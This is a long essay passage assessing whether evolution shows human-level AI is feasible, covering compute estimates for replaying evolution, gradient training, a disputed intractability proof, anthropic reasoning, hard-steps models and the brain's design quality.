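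Shulman and Bostrom count neurons rather than animals because testing the candidates usually takes more computation than any other part of a genetic algorithm. To score a candidate for intelligence, the computer plausibly has to simulate its brain as it develops, learns and thinks. Most of the world's neurons may well belong to insects. There are about 10¹⁹ insects alive, and if each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10⁵, the total would be 10²⁴, which is probably too high because many small insects have only a few thousand. Shulman and Bostrom then multiply by ten to cover everything from tiny crustaceans to mammals, which gives 10²⁵. Before farming, there were fewer than 10⁷ people with fewer than 10¹¹ neurons each, so they add less than a millionth of the insect total.

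The replay must simulate 10²⁵ neurons for a billion years. To finish in one year, it must run a billion times faster than real time, so the computer needs 10²⁵ × 10⁹ = 10³⁴ times the computing power needed to simulate one neuron in real time. The power needed per neuron depends on how detailed the simulation is. The table's middle column follows their figures for this, and the last column multiplies them by 10³⁴.

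| What the simulation represents | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for the replay |
|---|---|---|
| Systems of neurons, without modelling each one | 1 to 10 | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ |
| Very simple model neurons | 1,000 | 10³⁷ |
| The electrical behaviour of each neuron (the Hodgkin–Huxley model) | 1,200,000 | about 10⁴⁰ |
| Each neuron in many separate segments | about 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ | about 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁴ |

The range is therefore 10³⁴ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s. Shulman and Bostrom give 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴. Their upper figure follows from their inputs, but the lower one is a thousand times too small. It would mean simulating each neuron with a thousandth of a FLOP/s, or one operation about every 17 minutes.

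Correcting the slip strengthens one of Shulman and Bostrom's conclusions, that even a century of progress would not close the gap. The most powerful supercomputer when they wrote, Japan's K computer, managed about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were taking about 6.7 years to become ten times faster. A century at that rate would make a machine like K nearly 10¹⁵ times faster, bringing it to almost 10³¹ FLOP/s. That is just short of their printed figure, but a thousand times too slow for the corrected one. At the same rate, reaching 10³⁴ would take about 120 years from 2012, and reaching 10⁴⁴ nearly 190.

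The top supercomputers have since passed 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. AI systems can use less precise arithmetic, and a modern AI chip can do around 10¹⁵ such operations per second, so a data centre with a million of them would reach about 10²¹. That is 100,000 times K's speed, although the arithmetic isn't quite comparable. The data centre would still be 10¹³ times too slow for the least demanding replay in the table and 10²³ times too slow for the most demanding. Running the program for ten years instead of one would narrow these gaps only tenfold.

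### Evolution's wasted effort

Nobody would replay evolution exactly as it happened, because natural selection is a very inefficient way to produce intelligence. It favors animals that leave more descendants, and intelligence is only one way to do that, often one with drawbacks. A better brain may need more food or take longer to mature, which can outweigh the benefits. In a very dangerous environment, an animal may not live long enough to benefit from learning. When selection for intelligence is weak, each improvement spreads slowly, which delays any later improvement that builds on it.

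Shulman and Bostrom describe other waste that an engineer could avoid fairly easily. Much of natural selection goes into contests unrelated to intelligence, such as the one between immune systems and parasites, in which each side keeps changing to keep up with the other. Mutations that have always been lethal keep occurring. If two mutations tend to have similar effects, an engineer can test one and make a good guess about the other, whereas natural selection has to try both. A population can also get stuck with a design that every small change makes worse, even though a much better one exists. An engineer could then allow more variation for a while, or set a series of intelligence tests, each only slightly harder than the last.

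An engineer might also learn what she needs to know about a candidate with a small fraction of the computing needed to simulate its whole life, by setting it abstract problems in a simple artificial world. A sceptic may doubt that general intelligence would develop in such a world and want one closer to that of our ancestors. Evolution took place in the real world, but a programmer would have to simulate one, and the estimate of 10³⁴ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s doesn't include bodies or surroundings. Simulating them down to the last particle would be infeasible. Building robot bodies instead would tie the process to real time, so important developments might take millions of years. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the environment most like nature would be the best one for breeding intelligence. They are probably right, but nobody has shown how simple the environment could be.

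Shulman and Bostrom admit that they can't give even a rough estimate of how far an engineer could reduce the computation altogether. For all they know, the reduction could be "5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude", and whether the replay is feasible depends on which. With a reduction of 5 orders, the replay would need between 10²⁹ and 10³⁹ FLOP/s, far beyond any existing computer. With 10 orders, the least demanding version would need 10²⁴, about a thousand times what the million-chip data centre can do. With 25 orders, the most demanding version would need 10¹⁹, which that data centre could easily handle, and the least demanding would need 10⁹, which is less than a phone can do.

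An estimate of the computing power needed that ranges from a phone to a machine nobody may ever build doesn't support "before long". Shulman and Bostrom conclude that a straightforward replay of evolution is severely out of reach, and that the second version depends on how much computing power clever search can save. They fall back on the argument from problem difficulty. This seems right, and it means the second version still needs skilled engineers, because a large saving would have to come from people who knew which parts of evolution to leave out.

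### Training by gradient

Most current AI systems learn by gradient descent rather than by a genetic algorithm. A neural network starts with random weights and makes a prediction, such as the next word in a passage of text. A program compares the prediction with the real word and calculates the error. It then works backwards through the network's arithmetic to find how much a slight increase in each weight would raise or lower the error. The list of these effects is the gradient. The program adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats the process an enormous number of times.

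Natural selection has nothing like a gradient. Mutations occur at random, regardless of whether they would help, and spread or die out depending on how their carriers fare. If an animal starves, its death doesn't show which of its genes was at fault. To measure the effect of each weight in a network with a billion weights, an engineer would have to change them one at a time and run the network a billion times. Calculating the gradient gives all billion effects with roughly the computation of a few runs. Evolution narrows this gap somewhat, since a large population tests many mutations at once and sex keeps reshuffling them into new combinations. But selection still depends only on how animals live and die, whereas a gradient shows which way to change every weight.

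Most of what an animal learns dies with it. A crow that works out how to open a box doesn't pass the trick on in its genes. A network, by contrast, keeps every adjustment that training makes, and anyone can copy the finished weights in minutes. Training therefore does some of what evolution does and some of what education does, but not all of either. It works only if the error changes fairly smoothly as the weights change, and people still have to choose the network's wiring and the measure of error, partly by theory and partly by trial and error. Training also needs examples. Language models learn from huge quantities of text that people wrote, whereas evolution worked without any such material.

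For these reasons, the success of gradient training is poor evidence for the second version of the argument. A language model that can write a working computer program doesn't show that random variation and selection could produce one, or that doing so would take 10³⁴ FLOP/s rather than a million times more. The model wasn't trained that way, and it learned from text written by people who already had human-level intelligence.

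It is much better evidence for premise 3 of the first version, that what isn't hard for evolution isn't extremely difficult for engineers. Engineers found a search method that natural selection could not have used, and with it they have built systems with abilities that only people had before, such as holding a conversation. Whatever today's systems lack, making them took at least a trillion times less computing than the least demanding replay of evolution, which would need 3 × 10⁴¹ operations. Even a year's work on the million-chip data centre would come to about 3 × 10²⁸.

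This is the outside evidence that Shulman and Bostrom said premise 3 would need. As they also described, the better gradient training works, the less anyone needs evolution as a reason for confidence. Moravec had to point to crows and octopuses in 1976 because he had no impressive machines, but someone making the case now would probably start with machines.

### A proof that learning is intractable

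Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved that nobody can feasibly create human-level AI by learning from data. The paper opens with the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are possible in principle. Its authors don't dispute that the brain is a physical system, and they grant for the sake of argument that thinking is a kind of computation, which would mean that a suitable program exists. They deny that anyone could find it in a reasonable time.

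Their proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has every advantage. She can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and of what people do in them. The examples contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Her task is to find a program *A*, no longer than some fixed limit, that behaves in a roughly human way. Van Rooij and colleagues set the standard very low:

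Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

Here *s* is a situation that takes up to *n* binary digits to describe, *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ is the set of behaviours a person might show in that situation. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and a person might show 10 of them, random choice succeeds 1 per cent of the time. Dr Ingenia's program has to beat 1 per cent by a margin, ε(*n*). The margin may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. She doesn't have to find such a program every time, as long as her chance of finding one doesn't shrink faster than that either.

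The proof connects her task to a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives a supply of examples, each a string of *n* binary digits followed by a single digit as its answer. The solver knows in advance that either a short, efficient program predicts the answer perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and has to say which is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this puzzle is NP-hard. Nearly all computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that the time any method needs to solve every case of an NP-hard problem grows explosively as the cases get larger.

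Suppose Dr Ingenia had an efficient learning method. She could feed it the examples from the puzzle, treating each string as a situation and each answer as a behaviour, and test the resulting program on fresh examples. If the program did better than chance, the first possibility would be true. If repeated attempts all failed, the second would almost certainly be true. She would then have an efficient solution to a problem that has no efficient solution, so her learning method can't exist.

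Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which may look human in casual tests but will fail in exponentially many situations. They also rule out building the mind in pieces. If engineers could efficiently make the parts and efficiently join them, they could efficiently make the whole, which the theorem shows is impossible.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the mistake in the step where Dr Ingenia feeds her method the puzzle. Her task was to learn from examples of human behaviour, but the puzzle's examples can follow almost any pattern that a computer can generate efficiently. A method could learn human behaviour extremely well and still fail on the puzzle without contradiction. The proof rules out a method that learns every such pattern, which nobody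 needs and which computer scientists already believed impossible.

Guerzhoy shows that something must be wrong with the proof by applying it to other tasks. Its mathematics does not depend on the examples being human behaviour, so it would also "prove" that no computer can feasibly learn to sort the photographs in ImageNet, a collection that neural networks learned to classify in 2012, or even to tell bright pictures from dark ones. A general problem can be very hard while many particular cases of it are easy, and human behaviour is a particular case with a lot of structure. Chess players, for example, follow the rules of chess, which exclude most of the moves that an arbitrary pattern could contain.

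This objection looks decisive against the proof as it stands. The low standard makes the problem worse, because language models plainly do better than choosing at random from all possible strings of letters, which would almost never produce a sensible reply to a question. Van Rooij and colleagues would answer that their result concerns what happens as situations become more complex, and that success on easy cases doesn't carry over. But a result about growth doesn't show at what size the growth becomes unmanageable, and people deal with situations of limited size.

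Guerzhoy thinks that repairing the proof would first require an exact mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has. One might try to avoid this by finding some part of human behaviour that no method could learn. People can follow step-by-step procedures, and some procedures scramble their inputs so thoroughly that examples don't help predict the result. But people can't hold much in their heads, so they usually carry out long procedures on paper. The learning problem may become much easier if the examples include this written working. Without it, the problem may become unnatural, like predicting messages in a secret code without seeing the key. People would fail at that too, so failing would hardly count against a machine's intelligence.

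A repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive biases, the tendencies that make a learning method better at some patterns than at others. No method is best at everything, but a method may suit a particular subject. The networks that first succeeded on ImageNet did so partly because their wiring suited natural images. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human-level AI is learnable, and he allows that people may never find the right biases for it. Such biases must exist, though, because every child learns within a few years to talk and behave much like the people around her, and does so from far less text than a language model reads. Evolution had already shaped her brain for this kind of learning.

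## Was the evolution of intelligence a matter of luck?

Both versions of the evolutionary argument assume that because human intelligence evolved, it can't be very hard to evolve. The same inference works well for sonar. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, hardly any planets would have it, and people probably wouldn't find it on their own. Bats and dolphins have it, so it probably isn't extremely hard. As Shulman explains in his slides, intelligence is different because a planet where it failed to evolve would have nobody on it to notice.

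This is an observation selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because only certain outcomes leave anyone to observe them. A pollster who interviewed only lottery winners would find that everyone interviewed had won, whether the odds were one in ten or one in ten million.

Shulman and Bostrom describe two scenarios for the evolution of intelligence. In Non-hard Intelligence, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life produce human-level intelligence. In Hard Intelligence, workable designs are rare, no smooth path leads to them, and only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life produces human-level intelligence. The observable universe has only about 10²⁴ stars, so Hard Intelligence requires a universe far larger than the part astronomers can see, but nobody has ruled that out. In both scenarios, every civilisation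 finds that evolution produced its ancestors, so this finding can't show which scenario is true.

### God's Coin Toss

Whether our existence is evidence for one scenario over the other depends on an unsettled question about probability. Shulman and Bostrom compare the two leading answers. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you should treat yourself as picked at random from your reference class, a group of observers you belong to, such as "humans" or "intelligent beings". Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), your existence is also a reason, other things being equal, to favour hypotheses on which many observers exist over those on which few do.

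They illustrate the difference with a story. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates 10 people and puts them in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates 1,000 people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. Nobody can see into any other room. A woman who knows all this learns that she is in one of the first ten rooms. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

With SSA, she starts at one half, because she was certain to find herself in some room either way. Her chance of being in one of the first ten rooms was 1 if the coin landed heads, but only 10 in 1,000 if it landed tails. Bayes's rule then gives:

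P(heads | first ten rooms) = (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 1/100) = 100/101

Under SIA, she thinks tails is 100 times as likely as heads before she learns anything about her room, because tails would put 100 times as many people in her position. Learning that she is in one of the first ten rooms favours heads by 100 to 1. The two factors cancel, leaving her at even odds.

SSA and SIA affect the evolutionary argument differently. If the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, all of them will find that intelligence evolved on their planet, whether Hard or Non-hard Intelligence is true. The mere fact that intelligence evolved here therefore tells someone who accepts SSA nothing about how difficult its evolution was. But Non-hard Intelligence would produce about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many planets with observers like us, so someone who accepts SIA should multiply its odds by that factor. Even if all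 the other evidence favoured Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one, they should be almost certain that it is false.

Shulman gives collective betting as one reason for accepting SIA. If everyone in the story bets a pound on tails before learning their room number, 1,000 people win when the coin lands tails and only 10 lose when it lands heads. But SIA has a serious drawback, because anyone who accepts it and gives even the slightest probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us has to become certain that we live in one. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) add in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* that SIA would make it hard to refute a theory on which every planet has an absurdly large number of copies of itself "on other planes".

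SSA has drawbacks too. Its answers depend on the reference class, and philosophers have no agreed rule for choosing one. If the woman's reference class contains only people who know they are in one of the first ten rooms, her answer changes from 100/101 back to one half. SSA also leads to the Doomsday Argument, which treats a person's place in the order of human births like a room number. Just as a low room number favours the smaller group, being born early favours a short future for humanity. Philosophers have repeatedly proposed SIA as a way to avoid this conclusion.

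Even SIA doesn't favour the easiest possible evolution. If intelligence usually appeared within a few hundred million years, few civilisations would be on a planet as old as ours. Shulman and Bostrom think SIA is compatible with intelligence being some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, which is still far more common than one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Someone who accepts SIA can therefore accept premise 2 of the evolutionary argument without further evidence. Anyone else needs evidence that the selection effect has not biased.

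### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Other animals provide some evidence. The selection effect guarantees that each step essential to human intelligence happened at least once on the way to us, but not that any step happened twice, or on a branch of the tree of life that leads elsewhere. Convergent evolution, in which a similar ability evolves independently on separate branches, is evidence of the same kind as the bat's sonar.

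The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago. According to Shulman and Bostrom, it was a tiny worm-like creature with an extremely primitive nervous system, and earthworms descend from it too. Octopuses now have more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles do, and they can remember things, signal to each other visually and use tools. The ancestors of crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago, and those of elephants about 100 million years ago. Without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants use tools, have some sense of number and can recognise themselves in mirrors. Evolution therefore seems to have reached this level of intelligence several times from a very modest starting point.

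Similar behaviour could still come from the same inherited circuits. Two papers published in *Science* in 2025 address this question in birds and mammals. Both groups have similar sensory circuits in the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain, which in mammals includes the cortex. In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues (2025) compared these circuits in chicks, geckos and mice by working out when the neurons formed in the embryo and which genes individual cells were using. They found that the neurons form at different times and in different brain regions in the three species. In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), Marco Grillo, one of the researchers, compares the circuits to the wings of birds and bats, which do the same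 job but develop in radically different ways.

The other paper, *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues, 2025), gives a more mixed picture. It compares cells from chickens, mice and reptiles. Birds share most of their inhibitory neurons, which quieten other neurons, with mammals and reptiles. The excitatory neurons, which make others more likely to spike, are similar across the groups in the hippocampal regions but have diverged elsewhere in the pallium. Similar circuits apparently evolved separately, but with some of the same cell types. The circuits Rueda-Alaña and colleagues studied process sensory information, and a chick is not as intelligent as Betty, so the two papers are better evidence about the components of intelligence than about intelligence itself.

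The shared parts are a problem for the argument from convergence, because they could have evolved by luck. As Shulman and Bostrom point out, eyes evolved in many lineages, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same regulatory genes, which their common ancestor already had. The worm-like ancestor of octopuses and humans already had neurons, which Shulman and Bostrom say evolved only once. If something about those neurons was both essential to later intelligence and very improbable, then octopuses, crows and people all owe their intelligence to the same lucky event.

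Convergent evolution has also stopped well short of human-level intelligence. Crow or octopus brains might work in a way that can't be extended much further, just as a chess program can beat any person at chess but can't easily be adapted to other tasks. No other living species has reached human level, but that may be partly because of us. People have caused mass extinctions and become the dominant tool-users, and researchers still debate whether modern humans drove the Neanderthals to extinction. If the first species to reach human level usually prevents others from doing so, most civilisations will be alone on their planets even if intelligence evolves easily. This would explain why we have no rivals now, but not why none appeared in the hundreds of millions of years before us.

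Shulman thinks three possibilities remain. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve from something like a flatworm, there may be a very improbable step between crows and people, or the ancestral brain may have been unusually easy to extend.

### Carter's hard steps

The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that the timing of our arrival suggests that intelligence does not evolve easily. On current estimates, the Earth will support complex life for about 5.6 billion years in total, and people appeared after about 4.5 billion. Carter saw no reason why the time intelligence typically takes to evolve, which depends on biology, should be close to the time a planet stays habitable, which depends on its star. It could easily be much shorter or much longer. If it were much shorter, we should have appeared long ago. If it were much longer, most planets would become uninhabitable before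 intelligence evolved, and on the few exceptions it would usually evolve late, as it did on Earth. Carter concluded that intelligence is probably rare.

He proposed that the route to intelligence includes one or more hard steps, evolutionary transitions so improbable that they would never occur on most suitable planets. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Shulman and Bostrom quote, compares this to picking five locks by trial and error within an hour, when we hear only about the people who succeed. One lock might take ten hours on average and another a million years, but in the successful attempts both would take similar times to open, because anyone who took longer ran out of time.

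The mathematics is short. Suppose there are *n* hard steps that must happen in order, with small constant chances λ₁, λ₂, …, λₙ of happening per unit of time. The probability that all of them have happened by time *t* is approximately λ₁λ₂…λₙ*t*ⁿ/*n*!. To consider only the planets that succeed before their habitable period ends at time *T*, divide by the same expression with *T* in place of *t*. The chances cancel, leaving:

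P(finished by *t* | finished by *T*) = (*t*/*T*)ⁿ

We therefore cannot tell from the dates of hard steps how hard they were, but the dates do limit how many there could have been. For the Earth, *t*/*T* is about 0.8. With seven hard steps, only about 21 per cent of successful planets would have finished as early as we did, and with a hundred, fewer than one in a billion would have. The selection effect could have hidden enormous luck at a few points in our history, but it is very unlikely that evolution depended on such luck at hundreds of them.

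Hard steps also tend to be spread evenly through the habitable period, so two are unlikely to fall close together. Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one has occurred in the roughly 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. This narrows down where an engineer might face extraordinary difficulty, although a single hard step could be enough to stop her.

Some kinds of luck would not show up in the dates of evolutionary events. Suppose that nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, that only one kind in a million can develop into a human-level brain, and that whichever kind appears first takes over. Observers would then evolve only on planets that started with the right kind, and the timetable on those planets would look ordinary. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022), in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, speculate about something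 similar in the genetic code. Simpler codes may have been easier to form, but they might have limited how complex later life could become.

### How rare, and how sure?

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues turned Carter's argument into a Bayesian calculation. They considered four transitions: the origin of life, the origin of complex cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence. For each, they let the expected waiting time range from about five minutes to 10¹⁹ years, and gave every tenfold range the same probability. Before they used any dates, there was an 18 per cent probability that the Earth's chance of producing intelligence in time was better than one in a hundred. Including the dates reduced this to 0.03 per cent.

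Much of this result, which looks very damaging to premise 2, depends on the range of waiting times that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues allowed. The dates are strong evidence against quick transitions, because life would have passed through them sooner, but they can't distinguish slow transitions from almost impossible ones, for the same reason that hard locks all look alike. The researchers acknowledge this. They calculate that, with three transitions, an optimist would have to rule out expected waits of more than about 40 billion years to get even a 10 per cent probability that intelligence had a better than one in ten chance of evolving. They consider such a limit unrealistically low.

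They allow for enormous waits because some steps may need many features at once. If a transition requires *N* particular yes-or-no features and none helps until all are present, its chances shrink in proportion to 2⁻ᴺ. They suggest that language might have depended on such a combination. Others think that language evolved gradually, as the eye did, with each improvement useful in itself. This disagreement matters more to an AI engineer than the dates do, because it is about whether partial solutions work.

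*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) questions whether there were any hard steps. Carter had dismissed the idea that intelligence evolves easily, partly because he found it hard to think of anything that would have delayed our arrival. Geologists can easily suggest causes, such as a lack of oxygen. Judging by the highest settlements, people need at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently. The atmosphere did not reliably contain that much until about 400 million years ago, when 91 per cent of the Earth's history to date had passed. On this view, intelligence arrived late because the planet took a long time to become suitable for it.

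Mills and colleagues also doubt that a transition must be improbable just because it seems to have happened only once. Rival versions may have died out without leaving recognisable fossils, or the first version may have occupied the niche and kept others out. Biologists long believed, for example, that complex cells had gained photosynthesis by capturing bacteria only once, more than a billion years ago. Then they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same independently, some 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had died out in the distant past, nobody would have recognised a second origin.

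Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted the hard-step model. In their alternative, an oxygen threshold explains why people couldn't have appeared earlier, but it doesn't show that they were likely to appear afterwards. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tried a version of their calculation in which the last two transitions had to wait for suitable conditions, including enough oxygen. This made quick transitions much more plausible, but it still gave a probability of over 60 per cent that the chance of intelligence evolving was below one in a trillion. Much of that result comes from the range of waiting times they allowed, so the dates don't settle the matter for either side.

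In *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, the Earth scientist Andrew Watson (2025) keeps the hard steps but adds delays for planetary changes such as the build-up of oxygen. He estimates that these delays total about 1.5 billion years, which reduces the best estimate from four hard steps to between two and three. As the steps, he suggests oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells and the combination of traits that separates people from their closest relatives. He counts the human step as unlikely because he sees no fundamental reason why a technological species couldn't have arisen at any time in the past 500 million years.

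Astronomers may be able to test part of this. If there are no hard steps, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on suitable planets that are old enough. If photosynthesis was a hard step, Watson expects that astronomers will almost certainly find no oxygen-rich atmospheres produced by life. Neither result would show how hard it is for a brain like a worm's to evolve into a human one.

### What luck would leave standing

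The effect of evolutionary luck on the case for human-level AI depends on where the luck occurred. If the origin of life or photosynthesis was a fluke, premise 2 is false as stated, because evolution would hardly ever get as far as human intelligence. But engineers already have computers and electricity, so they can skip those steps. Luck in the evolution of the first neurons, or in the final step to humans, would weaken the case much more. Convergent evolution makes extreme luck unlikely between the first nervous systems and the brains of crows and elephants, but such luck remains possible before and after that period. Shulman and Bostrom judge that without SIA the evidence gives premise 2 mixed and perhaps moderate support. This seems fair, although the support is weakest for the step from crow-level to human intelligence.

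If intelligence evolved by a fluke, the evolutionary argument is much weaker. An engineer could not infer from evolution that small improvements lead all the way to human-level intelligence, or that a search as clumsy as natural selection would find it again. Evolving intelligence on a computer would look hopeless, since even a perfect replay of the Earth's history would nearly always fail. Shulman and Bostrom note that the programmer might have to simulate vast numbers of planets to get one success. Any confidence that engineers will succeed would have to come from their own record.

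Even if human intelligence evolved by luck, the more than eight billion human brains now working show that it is physically possible. Luck also matters less when there is something to copy. Brain emulation would copy the structure of human brains, and language models already learn from what people have written, so neither method has to repeat the evolutionary search that produced those brains.

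## How good a designer was evolution?

People who make the usual argument tend to assume that evolution did a mediocre job of designing the brain. An essay written for a 2023 contest on the risks of AI describes the human brain as a computer that runs on about 10 watts and was designed by a "blind idiot god". Its writer acknowledges that evolution had billions of years and an astronomical number of attempts, but thinks the brain has limits and quirks peculiar to biology, which silicon hardware already avoids.

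Although evolution searches blindly, a blind search can still find a very good design. To judge whether the brain is a poor design, we have to examine the brain itself rather than the process that produced it.

The case for human-level AI doesn't depend on the brain being badly designed, because engineers only have to match it. But a much cruder machine could equal the brain if the brain wastes most of its resources, whereas engineers will have to get nearly everything right if it wastes almost nothing.

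### Inherited parts

Natural selection favours whatever helps an animal leave descendants now, and never a change that would become useful only after ten more changes. Every animal is also a modified version of its parents, so a lineage has to stay alive through every stage of a redesign. The biologist François Jacob wrote in 1977 that this makes natural selection less like an engineer, who draws up a plan and orders the right materials, than like a tinkerer, who makes something that works out of whatever is lying about.

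The standard example of poor design by evolution is the recurrent laryngeal nerve, which connects the brain to the voice box. It runs down the neck into the chest, loops around a large artery near the heart and comes back up, a detour of several metres in a giraffe. In our fish ancestors, which had no necks, the corresponding nerve took a direct route past the same artery to the gills. As necks grew longer, the nerve lengthened little by little, because no small mutation could move it to the other side of the artery.

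Sometimes the small steps toward a better design are harmful. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) gives the example of the appendix, which is of little use and, without surgery, can kill its owner if it becomes infected. A smaller appendix seems more prone to infection, so natural selection may be unable to shrink it away gradually, and losing it all at once would take an unlikely mutation.

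The eye is a less straightforward example. In vertebrates the light-sensitive cells sit at the back of the retina and face away from the light, which has to pass through layers of neurons to reach them. The nerve fibres run across the front of the retina and leave through a hole, which gives each eye a blind spot. An octopus has its retina the other way round and has no blind spot. The vertebrate arrangement has advantages, although critics have often cited it as bad design. Light-sensitive cells use a great deal of energy and constantly renew their working parts, and facing backwards puts them against a layer of cells that recycles their pigment, close to a rich blood supply. Long cells called Müller cells guide light through the layers in front, much as optical fibres would, and those layers thin out to almost nothing where vision is sharpest. The arrangement may still be an accident of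 ancestry, but simply turning the retina round would probably make the eye worse.

### Parts that would be hard to improve

Some parts of the nervous system are close to physical limits. A rod, the kind of cell people use to see in dim light, gives a measurable electrical response to a single photon, the smallest possible amount of light. The wiring can also be very economical. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak reported in 1994 that the worm *C. elegans* has about 40 million possible orders for its clusters of neurons, and that the actual order needs the least connecting fibre.

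In *Principles of Neural Design* (2015), the neuroscientists Peter Sterling and Simon Laughlin explain much of the brain's anatomy with a few rules of economy, such as sending only the information the receiver needs, sending it as slowly as the job allows, and keeping wires short and parts small. The rules explain, for example, why most fibres in the optic nerve are thin and fire slowly, since a fibre that carries twice as much information needs more than twice as much space and energy.

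This is impressive, but it is evidence that brains are good at saving what was scarce for an animal. A designer with a warehouse and a power station wouldn't need to save wire so strictly. Even if a brain's components are excellent, they may not be arranged in the best way for proving theorems, and nobody knows how intelligent a given number of neurons could be. Human engineers have also built components that work at the physical limit, such as single-photon detectors.

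In *Intelligent design without a creator* (2017), the computer scientist Richard Watson doubts that evolution stayed blind. Genes switch one another on and off, and mutations can change the strength of these connections. Suppose an animal would do better if it were taller. If its front and back legs vary separately, growing taller takes several mutations, and an animal with only its front legs lengthened may be worse off. If past selection has linked the legs, one mutation can lengthen all of them, and every step is an improvement. In computer models, Watson and his colleagues found that selection adjusts the connections between genes the same way learning adjusts the connections in a neural network. Past selection can therefore make a lineage better at evolving, although evolution still has no foresight.

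If Richard Watson is right, the evolutionary argument is a little weaker, because evolution was a better designer than the argument assumes and engineers have less of an advantage over it. But although well-chosen connections make a random mutation more likely to be useful, animals still have to live and die to test it. The models also show only that lineages can learn in this way, not how much our own ancestors did.

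### Why haven't people evolved to be cleverer?

If a better brain were possible, one might expect natural selection to have produced it already. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg turned this thought into a test for proposed human enhancements, such as drugs that improve memory. The test, which they call the evolutionary optimality challenge, is to ask of any supposed improvement, "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" One good answer is that conditions have changed, so that we can now easily support a trait that once required too many resources. Another is that the improvement serves our goals but wouldn't have helped anyone leave more descendants. Natural selection may also have been unable to produce it, for lack of materials, time or a path of small steps.

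Bostrom and Sandberg devised the test for living bodies, where tampering can do hidden harm. A machine has no body to harm, but the test is still useful to engineers because some of the brain's limits only held intelligence back, while others may have helped produce it.

Head size seems to have been purely an obstacle for evolution. A baby's skull has to pass through its mother's pelvis, and walking upright restricts how wide the pelvis can be. Babies could have done more of their growing after birth, but a longer infancy was far more dangerous for our ancestors than it is now. Engineers don't face this problem, since a computer can fill a building, but it is less clear how much they gain from the extra size. Among people, according to Bostrom and colleagues, brain size and cognitive ability have a correlation of about 0.4, so differences in size account statistically for only about 16 per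 cent of the variation in ability. A milder limit on size also remains, because signals take longer to cross a bigger machine.

Food is the clearest example of changed conditions. The brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy, so a brain that needed even more would have been a disadvantage when food was uncertain. An engineer can buy more electricity, though she must also remove the heat it produces. Scarcity may also have helped brains by favouring compact solutions over wasteful ones, but this is speculation.

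Natural selection also favored different abilities from those an employer wants. Reading and formal mathematics are too recent for selection to have adapted the brain to them much. Bostrom and colleagues add that a hunter-gatherer had good reason to keep watching for predators, whereas an office worker has to look at one spreadsheet for hours. The brain is therefore probably furthest from ideal at desk work, and should be much closer to ideal at seeing, walking and handling things. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador quotes Moravec's remark that abstract thought is a new trick, perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and seems difficult only because people haven't mastered it.

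Some materials were unavailable to evolution. No organism seems able to make diamond or a continuous piece of metal, and Bostrom and colleagues think evolution could probably never have produced a fast silicon chip, however useful one would have been. They warn that the lack of a material explains a missing ability only if cells couldn't have achieved the same effect another way. That is probably true of speed, since no nerve fibre carries signals nearly as fast as a wire does. But silicon can't grow or heal as living tissue can, and chips are mostly flat, whereas a brain packs its connections in three dimensions.

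A brain also has to grow from a single cell inside an animal that must stay alive the whole time, so it can't be shut down for rewiring. Engineers can build a machine in pieces, test each piece and turn the whole thing on when it is finished. Training a neural network is partly subject to the same limit because it also proceeds by small steps, but a half-trained network doesn't have to keep itself alive.

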